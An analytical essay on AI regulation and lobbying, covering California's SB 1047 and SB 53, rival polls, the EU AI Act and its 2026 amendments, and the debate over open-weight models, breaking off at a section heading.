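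OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress in 2023 to license powerful models, so when the company opposed SB 1047, former employees accused it of supporting regulation only in the abstract. OpenAI rejected this as a mischaracterisation and said it still wanted federal rules. A single national standard has real advantages, and a developer could sincerely prefer it. But Congress was not close to passing one, so in practice OpenAI was choosing between SB 1047 and no binding rule. Wiener told start-up founders that he had no confidence that the federal government would act.

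Others described Anthropic's position in whatever way suited them. The company had offered to support the bill if Wiener made certain changes, including dropping the Frontier Model Division. In early August, *Poll*, a press release from the pro-regulation Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), accused Anthropic of lobbying against the bill. By the end of the month, after Wiener had adopted several of the company's requests, LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill* listed it as a supporter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more cautious, telling Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but that the company was not certain.

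Anthropic stood to gain from the bill because it already published a safety policy much like the one the bill required and sold itself to customers as a careful developer. It would also have faced the same audits and penalties as its rivals. Its requested changes reduced those burdens for every covered developer, including itself. A self-interested company would ask for such changes, but so would someone who thought the state should set fewer rules until it knew which ones worked. In his letter, Amodei openly weighed the remaining objections, which at least let readers judge them.

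Elon Musk endorsed SB 1047 at the end of August. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) quotes him as calling it a "tough call" and saying he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. That record was his answer to anyone who suspected his motives. His company xAI was building very large models and would have had to comply, so his support seems to go against his interest. But xAI was also trying to catch up with OpenAI, which Musk was suing, and a rule that slowed OpenAI might have suited him. We do not know which effect would have been larger.

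In *The Little Tech Agenda*, an essay published in July 2024, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz argued that the interests of start-ups were also the interests of the country. They were open about the firm's own interest but denied that it conflicted with the public's. The argument works for some start-ups, but it doesn't help us judge whether a burden on the public is justified when its interests and those of investors diverge. Y Combinator, which owns stakes in thousands of young companies, had a similar interest. It did at least invite Wiener to make his case to its founders, and he told them he would be open to dropping the Frontier Model Division.

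Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and one of the best-known researchers in the field, opposed the bill in an August 2024 article for Fortune, arguing that it would harm open-source development and university research. Her critics noted that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up, World Labs. Li did have money at stake, but she also ran an academic institute that depended on open models, and her argument was the one best supported by the bill's text. After the veto, she helped lead the expert group that Newsom set up to advise on frontier AI, which recommended more transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. This suggests that she objected to the design of SB 1047 and not to regulation as such.

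### The sponsors' interests

Supporters of SB 1047 also faced questions about their financial interests. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's three sponsors. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing. Opponents suggested that he was sponsoring a law that would create customers for his business. Hendrycks gave up his stake in July 2024 and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same.

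Hendrycks was one of the few people in this fight who answered a charge of self-interest by giving something up. Doing so removed the specific motive that critics had named, though he still stood to gain influence if the bill passed, and the center still depended on donors who worried about AI catastrophes.

Encode Justice, a youth-led nonprofit now called Encode, was another sponsor. It had no product to sell, though winning a major law would have raised its profile. Sunny Gandhi, its vice president of government affairs, questioned the companies' motives in turn, telling The Markup that they were fighting because "liability is alien to tech". That was probably true of some of them, but it did not address how developers could predict what strangers would do with an open model.

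The argument about Encode's motives intensified during the debate over SB 53. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed the group as part of its litigation with Musk, seeking documents about its funding and its communications on the bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the campaign. Encode denied that Musk funded it and called the subpoena an attempt at intimidation. Questions about funding are fair, but a subpoena is expensive for a small nonprofit to answer, and Encode was lobbying for a law that OpenAI would have to obey.

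### Rival polls

Both camps also claimed public support. In AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), 59 percent of Californians supported the bill in July and 20 percent opposed it. A month later, the *August 2024 Statewide Survey Polling Memo SB 1047* (2024), on a poll for CalChamber, reported 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against. AIPI found 65 percent support in early August and 70 percent towards the end of the month, so a collapse in support probably does not explain the difference.

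The wording explains much of the gap. AIPI told respondents that developers would be liable for a catastrophe if they "did not take appropriate precautions". CalChamber asked about "small startup companies" that might have to pay tens of millions of dollars for ignoring "orders from state bureaucrats".

| Poll | What respondents read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July 2024 | Safety tests and liability, then arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
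| CalChamber, August 2024 | Fines for small start-ups, then a warning that companies might leave | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with a critic of the bill | Wording agreed by both | More than 60% | About two-fifths as many |

CalChamber's question did not mention that the bill's main duties applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on computing power. The figure of tens of millions was possible for a covered developer, but the words "small startup" made it misleading. Wiener wrote that the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring", The American Prospect reported. He called it a push poll, a poll designed more to spread a message than to measure opinion.

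AIPI's question was closer to the bill, but AIPI wanted the bill to pass and could choose which features to mention. Few people would vote against "appropriate precautions". To its credit, AIPI also gave the opponents' arguments. The wording in its *SB1047 California Poll Crosstabs* (2024) includes their accusations of "fear mongering" and "red tape", and their worry about small and open-source developers.

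AIPI and Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher who opposed SB 1047, agreed on the wording of the most useful poll. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that more than six in ten voters still supported the bill. AIPI and Ball each had an incentive to reject wording that favoured the other side, so this poll is better evidence than either camp's own.

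The pollsters used different samples and asked on different dates, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. It also doesn't measure how firmly people held their views. Most respondents were probably hearing the details for the first time, so a paragraph of description could change their opinions a lot. The broad finding fits surveys from many countries, in which majorities favour regulating AI.

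CalChamber's poll also found that 51 percent of likely voters wanted AI policy made at the federal level and 25 percent at the state level. OpenAI could have cited this in its favour, though voters who want federal policy may not prefer having no state law while they wait for Congress.

### The veto

Newsom's reasons for vetoing the bill differed from its opponents' main arguments. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and rejected the view that the state had no role in regulating national security risks. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could create "a false sense of security". He also complained that it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks.

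Newsom faulted the bill for reaching only large companies, almost the reverse of the fear among Y Combinator's founders that it would reach small ones. A law that followed his reasoning by regulating any sufficiently dangerous model, whatever it cost to train, might have hit start-ups much harder.

Newsom had interests of his own, since he governs a state whose economy and tax revenue depend heavily on technology companies. His veto message began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The bill's sponsors cited the same figure in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024) as a reason to regard the veto as a setback for responsible AI around the world. Economic Security California Action also cited the polls in its own statement,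 *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). CalChamber (2024) thanked Newsom and said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation".

### SB 53 as a test of the objections

Wiener built SB 53 on the recommendations of Newsom's expert group. The Senate gave it final approval 29 to 8 on 13 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). New York's legislature had passed a related bill, the RAISE Act, that June.

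According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the law's full requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. Developers that pass only the computing threshold have lighter reporting duties. Developers must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat.

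SB 53 kept the whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. It dropped the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, along with the shutdown requirement and the duty of reasonable care. An earlier draft would have required outside audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show.

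| Objection to SB 1047 | What SB 53 did about it |
|---|---|
| Start-ups would bear the cost | Met: the main duties apply only above $500 million in revenue |
| Open-source developers would answer for modified copies | Largely met: no ban on release and no shutdown duty |
| Developers could go to prison | Met, as it already was in August 2024: civil penalties only, of up to $1 million per violation |
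| The standards were vague or did not exist | Partly met: developers write their own frameworks, but "catastrophic risk" still needs interpretation |
| Computing power is a poor measure of danger | Not met: the threshold is still 10^26 operations, though a state department must review the definitions each year |
| Frontier AI is a matter for Congress | Not met: the law overrides local rules within California but remains a state law |

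The row on computing power is awkward for Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 for focusing on the largest models and then signed a law with the same computing threshold and a revenue test that narrowed its scope further. He could reply that a disclosure law does less harm if it covers the wrong models, and that his experts had recommended transparency. That is a fair answer, but it suggests he cared more about how heavy the duties were than about the threshold he had criticised.

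Anthropic had been cautious about SB 1047 but endorsed SB 53 shortly before the final vote. Meta, which had fought the earlier bill, called the new law a positive step after Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not formally oppose SB 53 but pressed California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead, in line with its earlier preference for a single standard. Andreessen Horowitz still objected. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, praised the provisions for start-ups but said that the law wrongly regulated how companies develop AI and might still entrench the largest of them.

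Supporters also had their own reasons to back SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, sponsored SB 53 too and could finally claim a victory. The University of California supported the bill and might host CalCompute.

Trade associations changed their positions less than the developers did. CalChamber and TechNet, which had fought SB 1047, also opposed SB 53, as did the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta. A company can sound constructive in public while its association opposes the bill, although an association's members have different interests and it may not speak for all of them.

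The Chamber of Progress argued in a letter that SB 53's safety protocols would impose a heavy burden on "startups and smaller companies". It also criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs that the final bill did not contain, possibly because the letter addressed an earlier draft. The final text required full frameworks only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which left little basis for the argument about startups.

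It is hard to tell from the developers' change of position whether their objections were sincere. Meta had objected to liability for open models, and its opposition softened when that liability disappeared. We would expect this if the objection was sincere, but also from a company that cared only about cost. The largest developers already published much of what SB 53 requires, and its maximum penalty is $1 million, compared with a possible $10 million or more for a first serious violation under SB 1047.

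## The EU AI Act, 2021 to 2026

OpenAI wanted California to accept compliance with European rules in place of the state's own, but in 2022 it had joined many others in lobbying Brussels to limit what those European rules would require. Businesses, governments and campaign groups fought over the EU's AI Act from the European Commission's first proposal in April 2021 until lawmakers amended it in June 2026. Opponents of strict rules first appealed to innovation, added appeals to European sovereignty in 2023, and by 2025 were mostly asking for simplification.

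### Rules for uses and rules for models

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a few practices outright, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. High-risk systems are legal but subject to the strictest rules. They include systems used in hiring, education, law enforcement and other listed areas, as well as safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as machinery. Their providers must manage risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and, before selling a system, show that it meets the requirements. Chatbots and image generators are subject to lighter rules, mainly to make clear that people are dealing with AI, and most other systems are subject to none.

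This design had a gap, because a large language model has no single use. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes how ChatGPT's popularity took legislators by surprise in 2023. They eventually added a separate chapter on general-purpose models, often called foundation models, which other companies can adapt to many tasks. Developers of these models must document them, inform the businesses that build on them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. If a developer used more than 10^25 operations to train a model, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then also test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report incidents. Open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation unless they count as a systemic risk,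 as the think tank CEPS (2026) points out.

A good deal of money depended on whether the law regulated uses of AI or the models themselves. Under rules for uses, the employer or hospital that applies a model pays for compliance, rather than the company that developed it, such as OpenAI, Google or Mistral.

### OpenAI's white paper

In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper on the draft AI Act. Perrigo (2023) published the paper in TIME the following June, in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. OpenAI wrote of its main language model, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but accepted that customers could use it in high-risk ways. It called its own safeguards "industry-leading" and worried that the draft would cover all its general-purpose systems by default.

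Some of OpenAI's objections were sound. A draft of the Act exempted providers that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had sufficient reason to think their systems might be misused. OpenAI pointed out that this rewarded companies for not looking for misuse. It proposed to exempt providers that ruled out high-risk uses, checked periodically for misuse and took reasonable steps against it. This would have fixed the incentive, and it would probably also have exempted OpenAI, which said it was already doing most of this.

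OpenAI also asked that safety updates not normally require a new assessment of the whole system. It opposed an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if its text could pass for human writing, arguing that the Act's labelling rules were enough.

Perrigo contrasted the paper with the public statements of Sam Altman, who was then touring world capitals to call for global AI regulation. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, said that OpenAI asked politicians to regulate it and boasted about its safety work, but refused when anyone proposed making that work a legal minimum. Altman's remarks partly support Leufer's criticism. In May 2023, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he soon withdrew the statement.

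I would not call the contrast hypocrisy on this evidence alone. The paper came out months before the tour, and a company can want much stronger future models to be licensed without thinking GPT-3 is dangerous.

The paper shows that when officials proposed a specific binding rule, OpenAI asked them to scale it back. A Commission source recalled that at a June 2022 meeting the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

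Parliament's negotiating text of June 2023 dropped the amendment on human-like writing and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It gave foundation models a shorter list of duties, an approach OpenAI said it had supported. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups. But Google, Microsoft and the US government had asked for much the same. The US government warned in a paper that duties on every provider would be "very burdensome" and sometimes impossible to meet (quoted in Open Future, *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers*, 2022).

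In March 2023 the two MEPs leading on the Act proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative German MEP, objected that this would cover many activities "that are not risky at all", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023).

OpenAI had also wanted the law to exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting a job advertisement. Legislators later agreed to exempt systems in the listed areas that pose no significant risk, and they let providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify. More than a hundred civil society groups called this a dangerous loophole. Parliament's own legal service, which was neither a company nor an advocacy group, also warned that it gave providers too much discretion.

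### What the lobbying counts measure

Most of the figures quoted about lobbying on the Act come from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, so large figures help its case. It does explain how it got some of them.

| Count | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MEPs' meetings on AI, January to 12 October 2023 | Entries copied from Parliament's records if their description mentioned AI | 185 of 277 with companies or trade associations |
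| Senior Commission officials' meetings on AI, 2023 | Meetings the Commission had disclosed | 84 of 97 with companies or trade associations, 12 with civil society, 1 with academics |
| Technology companies' EU lobbying budgets | Companies' declarations in the EU transparency register | €97 million in 2021, €113 million two years later |

The counts exclude undeclared meetings. For most of this period, Parliament required only MEPs with a formal role on a bill, such as its lead negotiators, to publish their meetings. The Commission's disclosures covered commissioners, their advisers and the heads of departments, but not the more junior officials who do much of the drafting. The budgets are the companies' own estimates and cover lobbying on every EU subject, including privacy and competition law, so nobody can tell from the register how much the companies spent on AI lobbying.

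The category of companies and trade associations is also a problem because it groups opponents together. Meyer (2023) noted in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that European publishers and musicians wanted strict duties on foundation models so they could find out what developers had trained on. A meeting with a music industry association would count towards the same total as one with Google.

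Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) put the corporate share of senior Commission meetings in 2023 at 78 percent, while its earlier figures work out at 87 percent. The later count may cover the whole year, but the group did not explain the difference. Either way, companies had far more access than anyone else. They also had more staff to use it. Meta, for example, sent governments a 134-page document with its preferred wording for dozens of articles and a justification for each change.

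### European champions

By autumn 2023, negotiators for Parliament, the Commission and the member states were discussing strict duties for only the most capable models. The talks broke down on 10 November. France and Germany wanted the rules for foundation models withdrawn, and Parliament's team walked out. In IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Voss's adviser Kai Zenner recalled thinking the Act had "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing.

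Italy joined them in a paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report in the Inquirer. The codes would have carried no sanctions at first. The three governments argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI rather than in the technology, according to TechInformed.

Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, made the same argument with an analogy. Willison (2023) quotes him as saying that people can write malware in the programming language C, but nobody regulates the language for that reason. The analogy is fair in that the harm depends on the use. But a programmer can read her own C code, whereas a company that builds on someone else's language model cannot see how the developer trained it or test everything it might do. Bareis (2023), in *BigTech’s Efforts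 to Derail the AI Act*, objected that the proposal would move compliance and liability from a few developers to thousands of small firms and public agencies. This objection weakens an appeal made on behalf of small European businesses, because most of them use models and do not train them.

Bareis weakened the case by listing Mistral and its German counterpart, Aleph Alpha, among the companies with the infrastructure to dominate the field. Mistral had about twenty employees, and the appeal to sovereignty was based on its small size. The argument was that Europe needed its own AI companies and that rules written for American giants would put them out of business.

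The main advocate of this view was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a co-founding adviser to Mistral. In 2022, while still in office, he said "we need more regulation", even if that meant a different framework from the American one. In 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which 150 companies warned that the Act would "jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". He also wrote that Parliament's rules would in effect ban European language models.

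His interests had changed between the two statements, but so had the draft, which had no separate duties for foundation models in 2022. Corporate Europe Observatory repeats a report that his Mistral shares earned him €23 million. A figure like that for shares in an unlisted company is usually a valuation, not cash received, but he still stood to gain a great deal if Mistral did well. The group also says the French ethics authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government. It reports criticism from French senators but no finding that he broke the rules.

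The start-ups had access to government. After a dinner with President Macron, Stanislas Polu, who founded the French start-up Dust, marvelled on Twitter that he could say something one week and hear it announced as policy the next. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Governments had their own reasons to listen. In an internal memo that April, officials at the German economy ministry had recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because the subject was getting so much press coverage.

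Voss, who had opposed the broad high-risk label in March, now opposed the exemption. He said even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency and cybersecurity, which was what Parliament was asking for. He had disagreed with each camp when he thought it went too far, which is some evidence that he was judging the rules on their merits.

Negotiators reached a deal in December. The table compares what the companies and governments had asked for in 2023 with the final Act.

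| Request | Who made it | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| No high-risk label for general-purpose models as such | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | Granted: they have their own chapter |
| No mandatory checks by independent experts | Microsoft | Largely granted: developers run the tests, though the Commission can order its own |
| No duty to disclose copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Refused in part: developers must publish a summary of training data |
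| No duty to tell people they are talking to a text chatbot | Google, Microsoft | Refused |
| Codes of conduct without sanctions | France, Germany, Italy | Refused: binding duties, with fines of up to 3 percent of turnover |

Campaigners nevertheless described the result as a heavy defeat. *Innovation or irrelevance*, from SOMO, a Dutch group that researches corporate power, wrongly states that self-regulation through codes of conduct "prevailed"; the duties are binding, and a code is only one way to meet them. Corporate Europe Observatory's claim that the deal deleted most of what Parliament had wanted, including checks on fundamental rights, is better supported. Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023) also faulted the deal for lacking mandatory basic safety standards.

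O's prediction of a prohibition was also wrong, though partly because the rules changed. When negotiators reached the deal, GPT-4 was reportedly the only model above the systemic-risk threshold, so Mistral faced only the lighter duties. Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable".

### Mistral's deal with Microsoft

In February 2024, weeks before Parliament's final vote, Microsoft announced that it had invested €15 million in Mistral and would offer Mistral's models on its Azure cloud service. RTÉ's *Microsoft's deal with Mistral AI faces EU scrutiny* quotes Kim van Sparrentak, a Green MEP who had worked on the Act, as saying that the story of European champions "seems to have been a front" for American lobbying. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, called Mistral's lobbying "legitimate but strong".

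The suspicion had some basis. According to MLex, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the talks had taken "some months of work", so they overlapped with Mistral's campaign. People involved in the negotiations had also noticed Microsoft and Google lobbying less towards the end. But Microsoft had no need to recruit Mistral if Mistral was already asking for what Microsoft wanted. Mistral had raised €105 million within weeks of its founding and had its own reasons to oppose the rules. A French official denied that the government had known of the deal in advance, according to The Star's *France had no prior knowledge of Microsoft's Mistral AI deal, official says* (2024).

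The deal weakened the sovereignty argument more than it cast doubt on Mistral's sincerity. A European developer that depends on an American company's computers does not make Europe independent, whatever the AI Act says. Open Future's *It's infrastructure, stupid* (2024) made this point. *Mistral AI in Microsoft's Orbit*, from the French international affairs institute IRIS, suggested almost the opposite, that the deal confirmed how hard it was for small European firms to cope with regulation. It added that the concessions had mainly favoured open-source models and might still help other European developers.

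### The code of practice and "stop the clock"

The duties for general-purpose models were due to apply from August 2025. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice explaining how developers could meet them. Its chapters covered transparency, copyright and, for the most powerful models, safety and security.

Meta called an early draft "regulatory overreach" and a "significant threat to AI innovation in the EU" in a confidential paper that Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported that the US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object. The US government had now opposed duties on general-purpose models under both Biden and Trump, and most of the companies concerned were American.

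The Commission published the final code in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, though Google warned that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the copyright rules in particular. Meta, which at the time published the weights of its leading models, refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

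Kaplan's second complaint is hard to settle because the Act describes the duties in general terms and the code fills in the detail. A developer could honestly read some of that detail as adding new duties. Refusing to sign did not release Meta from the Act, but it carried little financial risk at first, since the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Signing also had little downside, and it gave companies a clearer route to compliance and good publicity. Neither choice is therefore strong evidence of a company's principles.

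A week before the code appeared, Mistral, Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and other large European companies had asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. According to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025), they argued that companies needed a reasonable time to comply and that the EU should simplify the rules first. Start-ups including Synthesia and Lovable published a similar letter.

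The large companies' letter came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition that the investment firm General Catalyst had brought together, according to BeBeez. General Catalyst is American and had invested in Mistral, which complicates the appeal to European independence. This does not make the coalition a front group, since General Catalyst hardly controls Airbus or Mercedes-Benz.

Mistral's statements are difficult to reconcile, though a company can find a law workable and still prefer to have it later. In March 2025 Mensch said that the Act was "in a workable state" and that Europe had bigger problems, such as its fragmented market (Bertuzzi (2025)). Four months later his company wanted a two-year pause, and within weeks it signed the code.

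### Late standards and overlapping laws

The companies were right about the timetable. The best evidence is a research note from the European Parliament itself, *AI Act* (2025), which its staff updated in October 2026. A provider that follows an official technical standard gets a legal presumption that its system complies with the Act. Without a standard, the provider has to work out for itself what the law's general phrases require, and hope that regulators agree.

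In May 2023 the Commission requested the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. The two European standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, two months after most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. Parliament's researchers reported the delay although it reflects badly on the EU, and they had no commercial reason to do so.

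Companies are partly to blame. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes an anonymous participant who said that large technology companies dominate standard-setting because they can afford the staff. Their dominance would make the standards friendlier to industry, but it does not explain why the standards were late.

The complaint about overlapping laws is also reasonable, at least for AI inside products. A machine with an AI safety component must satisfy both the machinery rules and the AI Act. Mistral AI complains of "legal quagmires" and Siemens wanted an end to "double regulation", but both companies would save money if legislators agreed with them. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), a commentary by a legal scholar with no product to sell, reaches a similar conclusion and faults the Act for demanding too much of high-risk systems. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European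 Central Bank, criticised the Act in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. SOMO objects that he heard from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft but from only one consumer organisation.

None of this justified pausing the whole Act. The late standards were for high-risk systems, so they were no reason to delay the duties for general-purpose models, which had a code of practice.

### The Digital Omnibus

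The Commission ruled out a pause in July 2025, but in November it proposed one for the high-risk rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU* (2026) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl compared the package with companies' lobbying papers and found many similarities. These similarities show that the Commission and the companies agreed but cannot show that lobbying was the cause, and the missing standards were a sufficient reason for the high-risk delay.

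Talks on reforming the Act stalled in spring 2026 over AI in industrial products. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted to ease the rules for products that other laws already covered. Benifei replied that moving all of these products out of the Act would split it into "twelve separate compliance logics", as quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. Both claimed to be defending simplicity, Merz for a manufacturer with one product and Benifei for the law as a whole.

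The European Parliament approved a compromise in June. Its press release, *AI Act* (2026), presented the changes as "simplification measures" that kept the Act's main provisions. The Council of member states gave final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

| Change | Before | After | Is it simpler? |
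|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 | No, later |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 | No, later |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 | No, later |
| National test environments where firms can try out AI under supervision | August 2026 | August 2027 | No, later |
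| Duties of smaller organisations | Fuller | Lighter | Yes |
| AI that makes sexual deepfakes of real people or child abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from December 2026 | No, a new rule |

ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, by the public policy scholar Philip Haynes, confirms that smaller organisations got simpler obligations. For everyone else, "simplification" mostly meant delay. Raposo, who had wanted a real reduction in the burden, called the changes "more cosmetic than real". Her description fits the final changes to the AI Act better than campaigners' description of the original package as a major deregulation. Still, the delay will deprive people whom a hiring system treats unfairly before December 2027 of real protection.

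The "competitiveness" argument is harder to test. Anyone who sells a high-risk system in the EU must obey the Act, so it does not favour American companies over European ones there. But fixed costs are a heavier burden for small firms, and a European start-up usually has to comply from its first sale, while an American one can grow at home first. The lighter duties for small organisations address that problem, but the general delay helps Microsoft as much as it helps a start-up in Lyon. The later date for national test environments postpones a part of the Act meant to help new firms.

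The European Commission has used the same appeal in the law's favour. On its *AI Act* page, it still credits the Act with positioning Europe "to play a leading role globally" in AI. The high-risk rules do not yet apply to anyone, so there is no evidence so far that they would put European companies ahead or behind.

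## Open-weight models and the July 2026 letter

European legislators exempted most open-source models from some of the AI Act's paperwork, and California dropped the duties that open-source developers had feared most in SB 1047. In July 2026 the US government seemed ready to restrict open models, at least those from China. More than 200 companies signed a letter defending open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign, and published its own position three days later. Both sides appealed to security, and most of the companies involved had a lot of money at stake.

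### What openness gives and what it costs

Anyone can download and adapt an open-weight model, so a university or a small firm can build on one without training its own. The resulting competition pushes prices down. Outside researchers can also examine the model in ways that a company selling access could refuse to allow.

The drawback is that nobody can take the weights back once they are released. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how governments treat these models, points out that people can also bypass the built-in safeguards. They can fine-tune the model, or "jailbreak" it by wording requests so that it answers what its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks work on closed models too, but the developer of a closed model can watch for them and ban the user.

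A closed developer can also withdraw a model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time and switched both models off for everyone. No government could switch off a model that people have already downloaded. Whether this is a strength or a danger depends largely on what the model can do.

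The International AI Safety Report put open models less than a year behind closed ones, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). A British government institute later estimated a gap of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Defenders therefore have roughly that long to repair the weaknesses that the best closed models can find before attackers get a free model that finds them too. Researchers are trying to make safeguards harder to remove, for instance by filtering what a model learns during training, but this work is at an early stage.

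### From the Mozilla statement to the Muse models

In October 2023, just before a British summit on AI safety, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on openness in AI. The signatories, who included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accepted that open models carried risks. But they called the idea that only tight, proprietary control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They cited experience with software, which public scrutiny had often made safer. Mozilla had a long record of supporting open software, but it also had a small commercial interest, having set up a company to build open-source AI earlier that year.

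Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the fullest corporate case for open models in a July 2024 essay published alongside the Llama 3.1 models. He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that overtook companies' private versions of Unix, and argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. He also acknowledged Meta's business reasons. "Selling access to AI models isn't our business model," he wrote, so giving Llama away did not undercut the company's revenue. He also did not want Meta to depend on a rival's platform again, as it had on Apple's.

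A week later the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the US Commerce Department, published a report that President Biden had ordered on open weights. It examined marginal risk, meaning the danger open weights add beyond that of closed models, search engines and other existing tools. The agency, which sold no models, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for more capable models later, a conclusion that gave neither camp what it wanted. It recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act.

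Meta began to hedge in July 2025, when Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". This was only a partial reversal, because he had said in an April 2024 interview that Meta would stop releasing models if their abilities made it irresponsible. But Meta's commercial position was changing too. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its expensive new Superintelligence Labs, without releasing the weights. Outsiders were offered only a private preview, and Fortune (2026) described the model as "even more proprietary" than its rivals' paid ones. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

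Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October and called it the most capable American open-weight model to date. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Chen's *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026) reports that developers can download it from Hugging Face or use it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. As the headline indicates, the release came with conditions. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) also uses the term "open-weight", which is more accurate than the "open source" label Meta gave Llama, whose licence required the very largest companies to ask for permission.

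In the same week, Meta was promoting a closed model, Muse Wonder, which it described as its most capable yet and which developers could use only through Meta's own services (Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*). Selling access to AI models had become part of its business. Meta said that it had given Muse Spark Open extra safety training and checked it against its internal risk thresholds, so safety may have affected the timing. But Meta's conduct since 2024 also fits the simpler explanation that it gives away the models it doesn't need to sell.

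### Three weeks in July

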